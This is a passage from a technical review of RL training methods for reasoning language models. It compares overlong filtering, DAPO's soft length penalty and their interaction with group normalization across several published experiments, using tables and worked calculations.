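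These results are good evidence against removing truncated responses from the baseline, since the same failure appeared on two tasks. Whether actor-only filtering is better than no filtering remains unclear, because it did better on coding, 13.9 to 12.9, but worse on mathematics. When the team repeated actor-only filtering on the coding task with different initial value models, two of three runs collapsed. The full EasyPPO method also changes how the value model learns from noisy rewards, and none of its runs collapsed.

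### Gains and losses at different caps

The most systematic comparison using GRPO is in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the report on an NVIDIA reasoning model by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025). They compared leaving truncated responses out of the loss with giving them a negative reward. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and trained it on mathematics in four stages with caps of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. They ran the comparison at each stage, always using the token-level loss and making one update per batch.

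Filtering clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of responses exceeded the cap at the start. The gain was smaller at 16K and nearly gone at 24K, and at 32K filtering lowered accuracy. The team explains the reversal by efficiency: without filtering, the model learned to write more concisely and so completed more of its answers within the limit. Its scores after the 32K stage, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Filtering, 32K evaluation | No filtering, 32K evaluation | Filtering, 64K evaluation | No filtering, 64K evaluation |
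|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The differences on AIME are small. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points for its AIME 2024 scores, so sampling noise could produce a gap of 1.2 points. The 2.9-point gap on the newer coding benchmark is more convincing, and all eight comparisons favor training without filtering.

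The team behind DeepCoder, an open coding model, argued that filtering helps a model use longer limits at evaluation than it had in training. Liu and colleagues dispute this because the unfiltered model still scored higher at 64K. But the filtered model gained more from the extra tokens on three of the four benchmarks, so the DeepCoder team may be partly right.

Later stages also used harder problems and a better-trained model, and each stage after the first started from a model trained with filtering. The higher cap may therefore not be the only cause of the trend from 8K to 32K.

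The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on another open reasoning model, gives a less favorable assessment of filtering at a short cap. It compares several ways of masking advantages in the first stage of training, using a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With "Adv-Mask-Before", overall training accuracy fell while accuracy among finished responses kept rising, as in the EasyPPO runs that filtered both models. Judging by its name, this method probably removes truncated responses before computing advantages, which would explain the resemblance.

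Masking slowed the decline in response length that the Skywork team had seen under the cap. But according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, it didn't improve results in later stages, when the limit reached 32K, and the team decided not to use it. The AceReason-Nemotron paper likewise reports that Skywork found no clear benefit, and notes that the ablation covered only the 8K stage.

In *Tricks or Traps*, Liu and colleagues tested filtering on the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-8B. Filtering helped substantially with an 8K cap and much less with a 20K cap. At 20K, filtered models wrote longer responses than unfiltered ones, as expected if filtering weakens the pressure to finish. At 8K, the paper reports that filtered models wrote shorter responses, which the calculation above doesn't explain.

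The paper also uses its 8K result inconsistently. It says filtering restricts long, complex outputs, and attributes part of Lite PPO's advantage over DAPO on the 8-billion-parameter base model to leaving filtering out. But the standard cap in its experiments was 8,192 tokens, close to the setting where filtering had helped most.

Liu and colleagues also measured the share of truncated responses that were stuck in a loop, by searching backwards from the point of truncation for repeated text. On the aligned model, this share grew during training without filtering, but fell considerably and stayed low with it. They conclude that filtering helps the model learn when to stop.

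That conclusion may be right, but the share of truncated responses that are loops can fall even if the number of loops doesn't. If filtering leads the model to write longer responses, more sound ones will hit the cap. For example, 60 loops are 60% of 100 truncated responses but 40% of 150. The number of loops per thousand responses would be a better test.

A less controlled case comes from Open-R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. Kalomaze reports that the team considered filtering essential to stability but later saw training rewards rise while benchmark scores fell. The team attributed this to small batches and found that performance was roughly stable with 128 prompts per batch instead of 32. Kalomaze suspects that filtering caused the decline, because hard problems tend to need long responses and so lose the most training data, but concedes that too many other factors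 varied to prove it.

### Do the share and kind of truncated responses explain the differences?

Filtering out truncated responses removes the unfair penalty on sound reasoning, but it also stops penalizing loops and hopeless attempts. Whether this helps should depend on which kind of response is more common. *Tricks or Traps* found that truncated responses were more often extended reasoning at 8K, and more often repetitive or unable to stop at 20K, which fits the larger gain from filtering at 8K.

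A simple calculation shows roughly where the balance lies. Suppose a fraction a of a group's responses are correct, so that the mean reward is 2a − 1, and a fraction q of the truncated ones would have been correct with more tokens. A truncated response then deserves an average reward of 2q − 1. The default gives it −1, while masking has the same direct effect as giving it the group mean. Treating the mean as fixed, masking is closer to the deserved reward when

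$$q > \frac{a}{2}$$

If half the group is correct, masking is the better approximation when more than a quarter of the truncated responses would have succeeded. That seems plausible for a model that writes long, careful solutions under an 8K-token cap. Responses stuck in repetitive loops would almost never have succeeded, so the default penalty is more accurate for them.

Masking matters more when more responses are truncated, but it can either help or hurt. With 30% of responses truncated, as at the start of the AceReason-Nemotron runs, masking can remove a lot of noise. But if most of the batch is truncated, it leaves too little to learn from, as in the failed run in *What Broke & Why*.

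The calculation assumes that a correct answer after the cap is as good as one before it, which holds only if the model is allowed more tokens in use than in training. The AceReason-Nemotron evaluations allowed 32K tokens at every training stage. A model trained with an 8K cap could use four times as many tokens at evaluation, so failing to finish within 8K did little harm to its score. In the 32K stage the two limits were equal, so every unfinished response counted against the model. Doubling the evaluation limit reduced filtering's deficit on AIME from 1.2 points to 0.6 and 0.3, though the deficit stayed at about 3 points on the newer coding benchmark.

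The evaluation limit may also explain why Skywork-OR1 and AceReason-Nemotron disagree about filtering at 8K. Skywork's training accuracy counts truncated responses as wrong, so it falls if more responses hit the cap, even if their reasoning is sound. The masking method may also matter, since excluding truncated responses' rewards from the mean removes the incentive to finish. Distilled models usually write long but coherent solutions, so if only the kind of response mattered, filtering should have helped Skywork's model.

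The EasyPPO results don't fit an explanation based on the cap. Actor-only filtering did better than no filtering at 32K and worse at 8K, the reverse of AceReason-Nemotron. The tasks differed between the two caps, and an unstable value model may have influenced the results more than the truncated responses did. Still, a rule such as "filter below 16K" would be premature. A team could check its own setup by letting a sample of truncated responses continue past the cap and counting how many reach the right answer.

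## How does the soft penalty near the length cap work?

DAPO's soft overlong punishment keeps truncated responses in the loss and gradually lowers the reward as a response nears the length cap, so the penalty begins before the response is cut off. This strengthens the pressure on the model to finish in time, which overlong filtering, DAPO's other way of handling long responses, weakens.

For a response of T tokens, *DAPO* defines the penalty as

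$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0, & T \le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-T}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}} < T \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1, & T > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the length cap and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the buffer below it, where the penalty applies. DAPO sets them to 20,480 and 4,096. A response therefore loses nothing up to 16,384 tokens. Each further token costs 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, until the penalty reaches −1 at the cap. The software adds this to the usual reward of +1 or −1:

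| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total reward if correct | Total reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A correct response always scores at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, so every correct response ranks above every wrong one. This holds as long as the largest penalty is smaller than the gap between the two basic rewards, which is 2 here.

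Many training setups use rewards of 1 and 0 instead. If the penalty stays the same, a correct response at the cap earns 0, the same as a short wrong one. To avoid this, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) converts DAPO's reward R to the new scale with (R + 1)/2, which halves the penalty along with the gap between correct and wrong rewards. The paper also measures an agent's usage relative to its budget, so the same formula works for any budget in any unit.

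The soft penalty doesn't remove the noise that DAPO describes. A sound but unfinished response now gets −2 instead of −1. The drop at the cap is also as large as before, since a response that reaches the right answer with its last permitted token earns 0 and one that needed slightly more room usually earns −2. The penalty can still help by shortening typical responses, so that fewer exceed the cap. It also lowers the reward for finding the answer and then rambling until the cap, from +1 to 0.

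### The formula in code

The DAPO guide from nano-verl lists three settings: a maximum response length of 20,480, a buffer length of 4,096 and a penalty factor f of 1. The code subtracts the buffer length from the maximum to get an expected length of 16,384, and then adds the following to the reward:

$$\min\left(-f\cdot\frac{T-(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})}{L_{\text{cache}}},\ 0\right)$$

With f = 1, this equals the paper's formula for every length up to the cap. A larger f makes the slope steeper. At f = 2, a correct response at the cap would get the same reward as a short wrong one.

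The code omits the formula's last case, the flat −1 beyond $L_{\max}$. That case can't arise if generation stops at $L_{\max}$, and a later guide from verl (2025) confirms that the setting for $L_{\max}$ is the maximum number of generated tokens. The guide also mentions a separate limit in the generation software, which takes precedence. If someone raised only that limit, responses might run past $L_{\max}$, and the penalty would keep growing. A response of 24,576 tokens would then lose 2 points, whereas the paper's formula limits the penalty to 1.

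*BFS-PO* (2026) interprets the symbols differently, so the last case does arise. It sets $L_{\text{cache}}$ to one fifth of the token budget, as DAPO does, but sets $L_{\max}$ to the budget minus $L_{\text{cache}}$. With a budget of 20,480 tokens, the penalty would start at 12,288, reach −1 at 16,384 and stay there until generation stops. Within the last 4,096 tokens, the only incentive to finish sooner would be avoiding truncation.

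### Where does the penalty start?

The paper's wording can also mislead readers about where the penalty starts. It describes a punishment interval that begins when a response "exceeds the predefined maximum value". This is correct if the maximum means the 16,384 tokens that the paper elsewhere calls the expected maximum length. But in the formula, $L_{\max}$ is 20,480, and no response gets longer than that. nano-verl's guide makes this mistake in a sentence that starts the penalty once a response exceeds the maximum response length. Taken literally, that means the penalty would never apply, though the code printed below the sentence is correct.

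The documentation for other libraries also contains errors. An older version of the Swift documentation starts the penalty at $L_{\text{cache}}$, while Swift's *DAPO* page gives the correct starting point. In NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, one comment in the example configuration describes the buffer length as the threshold before penalties apply, and another describes the factor as a penalty per excess token. The explanation below the configuration gives the correct starting point.

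With DAPO's numbers, these readings lead to very different penalties:

| Reading | Penalty starts at | Penalty reaches −1 at |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO's formula and verl's code | 16,384 | 20,480 |
| nano-verl's sentence, taken literally | 20,480 | 24,576, which no response reaches |
| BFS-PO's definitions | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| Older swift formula | 4,096 | 20,480 |
| NVIDIA's comments, taken literally | 4,096 | 4,097 |

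The older swift formula would have changed training considerably if anyone had implemented it as written. It would have subtracted 0.5 from the reward for a correct solution of 12,288 tokens, which DAPO's rule does not penalize. It would also have subtracted about 0.055 for a response of 5,000 tokens, which is about where response length settled in DAPO's training.

### What happens after group normalization?

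The model learns from advantages rather than directly from the rewards in the first table. Calculating the advantages involves dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can turn a tiny penalty into a very large one.

Suppose all 16 responses to a problem are correct and one of them has a penalty of size p. The mean reward is 1 − p/16, so the penalized response is 15p/16 below it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}\,p/16$. The advantage of the penalized response is therefore

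$$\hat{A} = -\frac{15p/16}{\sqrt{15}\,p/16} = -\sqrt{15} \approx -3.87$$

When the other fifteen responses in a group are correct and unpenalized, normalizing the rewards cancels out the size of the penalty. A correct response that runs one token into the buffer gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a correct response at the cap or a wrong answer would get. The other fifteen get +0.26 each. The token-level loss makes this imbalance worse. If the other fifteen average 5,000 tokens, 77% of the group's total weight goes to discouraging the one long correct response.

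In DAPO, dynamic sampling drops any group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. It counts correct answers and ignores the length penalty, so it drops an all-correct group even when the penalty gives its answers different rewards. nano-verl's example configuration also filters by accuracy, but the setting accepts the total score or reward instead. NVIDIA's version keeps any group whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero. If the penalty is added to the reward before that check, an all-correct group with unequal penalties stays in the batch, and length alone drives its update.

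All-wrong groups have the same problem. If fifteen responses hit the cap and receive −2 while one gives a short wrong answer and receives −1, the short one has an advantage of +3.87. Training would strongly reinforce a wrong answer because it was short.

### Mixed groups

In groups that pass the accuracy filter, the size of the penalty does matter. So does the difficulty of the problem. The table shows the advantage of a single correct response at three lengths when the other 15 responses have no penalty:

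| Correct responses out of 16 | Up to 16,384 tokens | 18,432 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.73 | +1.26 | +0.71 |
| 8 | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.06 |
| 12 | +0.58 | +0.04 | −0.51 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −0.70 | −1.54 |

On the hardest of these problems, the model still learns from a correct response that used the entire budget. On the easiest, the update pushes against it. If c is the share of the other responses that are correct, the advantage of a correct response becomes negative when

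$$p > 2(1-c)$$

A correct response is discouraged once the length penalty pulls its reward below the group average. If a fraction c of the group's responses are correct, and we ignore the penalty's effect on the average, this happens at a penalty of 0.2 when c = 0.9, about 820 tokens into the buffer. It never happens when c is below one half. DAPO's penalty is thus more lenient toward long correct responses on hard problems, although its formula has no term for difficulty.

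*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on a general-purpose reasoning model, builds this preference into the reward. Its penalty uses the same linear slope over a buffer, multiplied by a strength factor. For correct responses, the penalty is also multiplied by the share of attempts that solve the problem, so a long correct solution to a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time gets a quarter of the penalty. Wrong responses get the full penalty, and so do responses that reach the maximum length without finishing. Penalizing unfinished responses in full prevents the model from using up its budget on problems where the penalty would otherwise be weak.

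The soft penalty also separates wrong responses by length. In a group with 8 correct responses, 4 short wrong ones and 4 truncated ones, every wrong response has an advantage of −1 without the penalty. With it, the short wrong ones get −0.58 and the truncated ones get −1.35. This is sensible if truncated responses are mostly loops, but less so if many of them were close to a solution.

Even with the accuracy filter, heavy truncation can lead to updates that make wrong answers more probable. If 2 responses are correct, 4 finish with a wrong answer and 10 hit the cap, the mean reward is −1.375. Each finished wrong response earns −1, which is above the mean, so it gets an advantage of +0.38 and the update makes it more probable. The correct responses get +2.39, so the update still mostly favors correct answers, but it also trains the model to stop and guess. The verl guide recommends watching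 the share of responses that hit the cap and treats a value above 0.1 as a common sign of too much truncation.

A different normalization would remove the extreme case. Lite PPO divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a penalty of 0.00024 stays tiny because other groups in the batch have large differences in reward. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by a standard deviation at all, which also keeps the penalty tiny.

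### Strict limits and missing rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, studied a blunter penalty. They cut responses off at 4,000 tokens and gave every truncated response a reward of zero, the same as a wrong answer. Their aim, unlike DAPO's, was to shorten responses without losing accuracy. They started from DeepSeek-R1's distilled 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, which already reasoned well but at great length.

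At the start of training, nearly half of all prompts received zero reward for all 16 responses, mostly because every response exceeded the length limit. These prompts had no effect on the update, so the model learned mainly from problems it could already solve with short responses. A sloped penalty like DAPO's would not have helped, because it also gives the same reward to responses that all hit the cap and count as wrong.

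Later in training, by contrast, groups with 16 correct responses made up close to 40% of the batch. In a run without dynamic sampling, response length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to easy prompts. But groups with equal rewards contribute no gradient, so they can't have reduced length directly. More likely, they left fewer prompts from which the model could learn when a longer solution was worthwhile. With dynamic sampling, length fell quickly, then rose again as harder problems became solvable within the limit.

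The DLER experiments also compared two normalization methods. Before training, the team sampled 16 responses to each of 512 questions and measured how much the advantages varied within a prompt. The average variance was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Under GRPO's normalization, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as responses shortened. With normalization by the batch's standard deviation instead, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher at a similar length.

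The full DLER recipe combines batch normalization, a higher upper clipping limit, dynamic sampling and the 4,000-token limit. It reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's average response from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens across five mathematics benchmarks. The model's AIME 2024 score was 55.6%, compared with 55.4% before. So a severe length limit need not lower accuracy if the rest of the training setup is suited to it.

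Liu and colleagues then replaced truncation with three other length penalties and kept the rest of the recipe. Each penalty gave a different tradeoff between accuracy and length, and none was better overall than the others. Plain truncation was competitive and used the least training compute because it stopped generation at the limit. They did not test DAPO's linear slope, but the result suggests that the exact shape of a penalty matters less than how the algorithm normalizes and samples.

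### Filtering and the soft penalty in full DAPO

The *VL Norm* paper provides the most direct comparison of DAPO's overlong filtering and soft penalty. Its three runs all train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, an arithmetic game, using Clip-Higher, dynamic sampling and the token-level loss. One run adds overlong filtering, another adds the soft penalty, and the third uses neither.

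Filtering produced the longest responses, as one would expect when overlong responses aren't penalized. The soft penalty produced the shortest, and He and colleagues think it limited exploration and therefore performance. Neither technique improved accuracy. The best result, 91.3%, came from a fourth run that used neither technique and replaced the token-level loss with VL Norm.

The soft penalty in this test was probably much harsher than DAPO's. Its buffer was 2,048 tokens, and the paper's default length cap is 3,072. If the test used that default, the penalty started at 1,024 tokens and covered the last two thirds of the permitted length, compared with the last fifth in DAPO. The paper uses rewards of 1 and 0. Unless the team halved the penalty, the penalty per token in the buffer was four times as large as in DAPO, relative to the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers,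 and a correct response at the cap would have received no more reward than a wrong one. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about copying the penalty into a setup with short responses, but it is weak evidence about the penalty as DAPO used it.

According to nano-verl's guide, DAPO's developers left overlong filtering out of most of the paper's experiments because it overlapped with the soft penalty. Both are meant to help the model learn properly from the longest outputs. They also conflict, because if the loss ignores truncated responses, their reward of −2 can affect training only through the group's mean and standard deviation, and the penalty's slope directly affects only responses that finish inside the buffer.

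### Tests of the buffer and the penalty's strength

Few published experiments vary the penalty's settings. The clearest test of the buffer is in *Gazal-R1*, the report on a 32-billion-parameter medical model. The team tried ratios of 4:1 and 2:1 between the maximum length and what it calls the soft punishment threshold. Both gave nearly identical response lengths, but the 4:1 setting needed more training steps to reach them.

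If "threshold" means the width of the buffer, the penalty covered the last quarter of the permitted length in the 4:1 run and the last half in the other. The 4:1 run's slower convergence fits this reading, because a narrower buffer affects fewer responses. If "threshold" means the length at which the penalty starts, the 4:1 run had the wider buffer and should have shortened its responses faster.

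Mean response length in the Gazal-R1 run fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245, then rose to 465. The penalty applies only to responses longer than a set threshold, so it may not explain the whole fall. The training questions were also multiple-choice, so a model could earn the reward by guessing with hardly any reasoning.

*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest evidence against the penalty. It compares two GRPO runs of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, both with Clip-Higher and a response cap of about 15,000 tokens. One run added DAPO's penalty over the last 4,000 tokens. The run without the penalty reached 55% on AIME 2024, while the run with it stopped improving at 50%. The two diverged only after about 2,000 steps. Entropy stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 without the penalty and fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 with it. The paper concludes that the penalty made the model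 settle on shorter responses before it had explored enough.

The penalty's large effect is odd, because only unusually long responses can have incurred it. The penalty started at about 11,000 tokens, while mean length in the main run, which had no penalty, fell from around 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 within the first 1,000 steps. Group normalization may explain the effect. The run sampled 8 responses per prompt and did not use dynamic sampling, so if only one response in an all-correct group fell inside the buffer, its advantage would have been $-\sqrt{7}$, or −2.65, however small its penalty. All-correct groups also become more common as a model improves, which would fit the late divergence.

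The JustRL experiments don't test this explanation, and DAPO's results count somewhat against it. DAPO attributes a three-point gain to the penalty before dynamic sampling was added. But that run started from a base model, which presumably had fewer all-correct groups for much of its training. Running the JustRL recipe with both the penalty and an accuracy filter would show whether the filter makes the difference.

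*DARTS* (2026), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, reports that a larger length penalty than DAPO's lowered performance by 2% to 7% across downstream tasks. DARTS keeps DAPO's settings and controls length by choosing which sampled responses to train on.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found a similar pattern when it varied the strength of a different length penalty on 1.5-billion-parameter models. The strongest settings made responses much shorter but led to noticeably smaller accuracy gains. As the penalty weakened, accuracy rose and then leveled off, while responses kept getting longer. According to the paper, accuracy levels off once the penalty is weak enough for typical good responses to keep their positive advantage. Under DAPO's penalty, a long correct response loses its positive advantage when p > 2(1 − c).

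*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance, and identifies a mismatch between the penalty and the problem's difficulty as one of two causes. The penalties it analyzes grow with every token, so they affect all correct responses. DAPO's penalty does not affect most responses, so it should be safer, at least when the buffer begins well above the usual response length and the accuracy filter is on.

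## How much did each change add to DAPO's result?

The *DAPO* paper adds its changes to plain GRPO one at a time and gives the AIME 2024 score after each:

| Run | AIME 2024 (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | 2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 8 |

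The three length-related changes (filtering, the soft punishment and the token-level loss) account for 10 of the 20 points. Dynamic sampling added the most of any single change, and the token-level loss added the least. The split was very different in later runs by the same developers, and there are several reasons not to treat the numbers in the last column as the value of each change.

### The order of the changes

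Each gain in the table depends on the changes already in place. If two changes fix the same problem, the first one added accounts for most of the measured gain. Filtering and the soft punishment overlap in this way. The table may also understate the effect of the token-level loss, which was added after filtering. If filtering was still on, it had already removed the longest failed responses from the loss.

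Dynamic sampling probably adds more because it was added last, when the stronger recipe produces more all-correct groups for it to replace. Some of its 8-point gain may also come from undoing harm that the soft punishment caused in those groups.

*VAPO*, ByteDance Seed's PPO-based follow-up, instead removed one change at a time from the finished recipe. Removing Clip-Higher lowered the score by 14 points, from 60% to 46%, whereas adding it gained 2 points in DAPO's table. Removing the token-level loss lowered the score by 7 points, whereas adding it gained 1. But the seven drops in VAPO's table sum to 123 points, while the whole recipe improved on plain PPO by only 55. The changes depend on one another, so removing one can also cancel the benefit of others. For example, VAPO scored only 11% without its pretrained value model, even with the other six changes.

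### How large are chance differences?

Each AIME score averages 960 responses, so one percentage point is about ten responses. If the responses are independent, the standard error of a score (the typical size of its sampling error) is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{960}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

and that of the difference between two scores is at most 2.3 points. Sampling noise alone could therefore explain the gains of 1 and 2 points. The table also rounds to whole numbers, so the gap between 41 and 42 could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 2 points.

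Differences between training runs could matter more. Each row appears to be a single run, and Yu and colleagues themselves warn that small changes in data or settings can grow into substantial differences during training. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, a paper on weighting individual tokens, measured this by training Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO three times and changing only the order of the problems. The scores, averaged over three late checkpoints, were:

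| Benchmark | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 85.8 | 66.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 16.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 13.1 |

The standard deviation on AIME 2024 is 5.0 points. If the runs in DAPO's table varied as much, the difference between any two would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and only the gain from dynamic sampling would be larger than that. The 5.0-point estimate comes from only three runs, one of which went badly, and DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model may train more consistently. VAPO's three repeated runs had peak scores within a point of each other, but peak scores don't show whether a run declined later.

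The total gain of 20 points is much less likely to be due to chance, and the developers have since reached a similar final score with different code.

### The later runs in verl

According to the README in the *DAPO* repository, the paper's 50% came from an internal codebase with heavy engineering optimizations on top of verl. When the team wrote that note, it had confirmed only a partial recipe on the public version of verl. That run scored 44% without the token-level loss or dynamic sampling.

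By June 2025, the nano-verl guide listed two more runs, including one of the full recipe:

| Configuration | Paper (%) | verl (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher and soft punishment | 41 | 44 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 50 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 52 |

The token-level loss appears to add 6 points in verl and 1 in the paper, while dynamic sampling appears to add 2 in verl and 8 in the paper. Their combined gain is similar, at 8 points in verl and 9 in the paper.

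The 6-point gain isn't a clean measurement. The 44% run used Nvidia H20 GPUs, while the other two used H800s. Judging by the names of the software images, it also used older versions of PyTorch and of vLLM, the program that generates the responses. The type of GPU should mainly affect speed, but the generation software is a more serious concern, given the mismatch in token probabilities that Nohara and colleagues suspected in their own runs. The guide also warns that CUDA graphs, a setting meant to speed up generation, might lower model performance for reasons its developers had not yet found. It advises changing only one thing at a time, but the 44% and 50% runs differ in more than one way.

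The row without dynamic sampling shows roughly how much such details can matter. The paper's run scored 42% and the verl run 50%, although both used Clip-Higher, the soft punishment and the token-level loss. Code, hardware, filtering or chance must account for the 8-point difference, which is as large as the biggest gain in the paper's table.

The comparison for dynamic sampling is cleaner, because the 50% and 52% runs share their hardware, software image and code version. But the 2-point difference is within sampling noise, and the 52% run probably generated far more responses. The guide's example configuration samples 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512. If the 52% run used those values, it generated at least three times as many responses per round as it trained on.

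### When did the team drop overlong filtering?

DAPO's table implies that filtering stayed on in every row after the second. But the team left it out of most of the paper's experiments, and according to the nano-verl guide these included the best one, the 50% in the last row. The team must therefore have dropped filtering at some point after the 36% run. The guide doesn't say when, and the answer changes what the other gains mean:

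| Filtering dropped when the team added | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Clip-Higher | Clip-Higher raised plain GRPO from 30% to 38%, a gain of 8 points instead of 2 |
| Soft punishment | The 3-point gain compares the punishment with filtering; Clip-Higher and the punishment together added 11 points to plain GRPO |
| Token-level loss | The 1-point gain combines adding the token-level loss with removing filtering |
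| Dynamic sampling | The 8-point gain combines adding dynamic sampling with removing filtering |

The team left filtering out because it overlapped with the soft punishment, so it most likely dropped filtering when it added the punishment. If so, filtering was already off when the team added the token-level loss and can't explain why the gain from that loss was so small.

The first step, from 30% to 36%, can still be a fair test of adding filtering to plain GRPO. But it isn't part of the final model's gain from 30% to 50%, so we can't credit the length-related changes with half of that gain. If the team dropped filtering when it added Clip-Higher, the soft punishment and the token-level loss account for only 4 of the 20 points. If it dropped filtering when it added the soft punishment, the table doesn't separate the punishment's effect from Clip-Higher's.

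The verl recipe doesn't implement filtering and reached 52%, so DAPO can match its published score without it. Nobody has reported a full run with filtering that would show whether it helps or hurts.

### GRPO and DAPO in CreditFilter

Besides repeating DAPO with different problem orders, Zhao and colleagues compared it with a run they call GRPO. Both runs used the DAPO problems, a cap of 20,480 tokens, the token-level loss, the soft punishment and dynamic sampling. They differed only in the upper clipping limit, 0.20 for GRPO and 0.28 for DAPO. The comparison therefore tests Clip-Higher with the length-related changes already in place.

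Entropy fell to about 0.1 within 25 steps in both runs. It stayed low under GRPO. Under DAPO it later rose sharply, rather than slowly as Yu and colleagues had recommended, and it remained above 3 after step 263. An entropy of 3 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step.

Accuracy hardly differed, but the responses did:

| Measure | MATH500, GRPO | MATH500, DAPO | AIME 2024, GRPO | AIME 2024, DAPO | AIME 2025, GRPO | AIME 2025, DAPO |
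|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 83.3 | 83.0 | 26.3 | 24.4 | 18.4 | 17.7 |
| Mean tokens before the answer | 1,696 | 905 | 4,080 | 1,969 | 3,300 | 1,549 |
| Mean tokens in total | 2,020 | 2,848 | 4,553 | 5,361 | 4,266 | 3,667 |
| Responses that answer, then run to the cap (%) | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 7.8 |

The first two rows are averages over three late checkpoints, and the last two are from step 400.

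On MATH500 and AIME 2024, the DAPO model's responses were longer than the GRPO model's, but it reached its answer in about half as many tokens. Much of the extra length came from text after the answer. On MATH500, 7.5% of responses gave an answer and then kept going to the 20,480-token cap. Averaged over all responses, that is 1,536 tokens each, or 54% of all the tokens the model generated. On the two AIME sets, responses of this kind made up about 44% of the tokens. Mean response length would therefore be a misleading measure of reasoning length on two of the three benchmarks, because it was higher for DAPO even though the reasoning was shorter.

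This rambling added almost nothing to DAPO's score. When Zhao and colleagues cut every response off at about 4,000 tokens, DAPO scored 24.2% on AIME 2024, versus 24.3% at full length. The same cutoff lowered GRPO's score from 25.5% to 20.8%, because GRPO needed the longer responses. The rambling may also explain much of DAPO's high entropy, since a few very long responses contain a large share of the tokens over which entropy is averaged.

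In 3.8% to 5.0% of its responses, the base model already kept writing after an answer until it reached the length cap. The soft punishment only partly discourages this, because on hard problems a correct response at the cap keeps a positive advantage. The update then reinforces the rambling along with the solution, and the token-level loss gives long responses extra weight. However, the GRPO run used the same loss and punishment and learned to stop, so these can't be the whole explanation. Clip-Higher is a likely reason for the difference, because it kept the model's choices more varied, including whether to end the response or keep writing.

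These results don't show that DAPO generally fails to improve on GRPO. Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO with only one problem order, and a 1.9-point gap on AIME 2024 is small compared with the variation among their DAPO runs. Their DAPO baseline may also be weak. They note that another team reached 33.3% on AIME 2024 using DAPO with the same model and problems. That team used 512 prompts per round instead of 128 and reported its best checkpoint. More training didn't close the gap in CreditFilter, where DAPO scored 25.9% at step 400 and 25.6% at step 600.

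### Entropy and stability in other comparisons

Other teams have published curves for GRPO and DAPO, but they also use these labels for different sets of changes. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a paper on unusually long training runs, "DAPO" means only Clip-Higher. Clip-Higher slowed the early fall in entropy that the team saw under GRPO without a KL penalty. The team's final setup combined Clip-Higher with a KL penalty, which the original DAPO recipe removed.

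*CE-GPPO* (2025), which proposes a different clipping method, found a pattern similar to CreditFilter's. Entropy fell to around 0.06 under plain GRPO. Clip-Higher kept it higher while accuracy improved steadily, but entropy began to rise again around step 300, which the paper interprets as a possible sign of too much exploration. The team also tried adding an entropy bonus to the objective. Entropy still fell to about 0.06 with a coefficient of 0.001, while with 0.003 it grew out of control and performance dropped substantially. Clip-Higher was easier to use than the bonus in these runs.

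*GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025), by contrast, reports that its DAPO baseline's entropy kept declining. The paper's own methods give more reward to tokens where the model was uncertain in successful responses. With these methods, entropy recovered and responses grew longer, which the paper treats as evidence of useful exploration. This interpretation of rising entropy conflicts with that of *CE-GPPO*. In light of CreditFilter, it would also be worth checking whether the added length came before or after the answer.

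*λ-GRPO* (2025) repeats the DAPO paper's claim that DAPO has higher entropy than GRPO but does not independently confirm it. It plots DAPO's entropy only against that of its own method, which learns how to weight tokens during training. That method kept entropy above DAPO's with responses of about the same length, so more varied output need not be longer.

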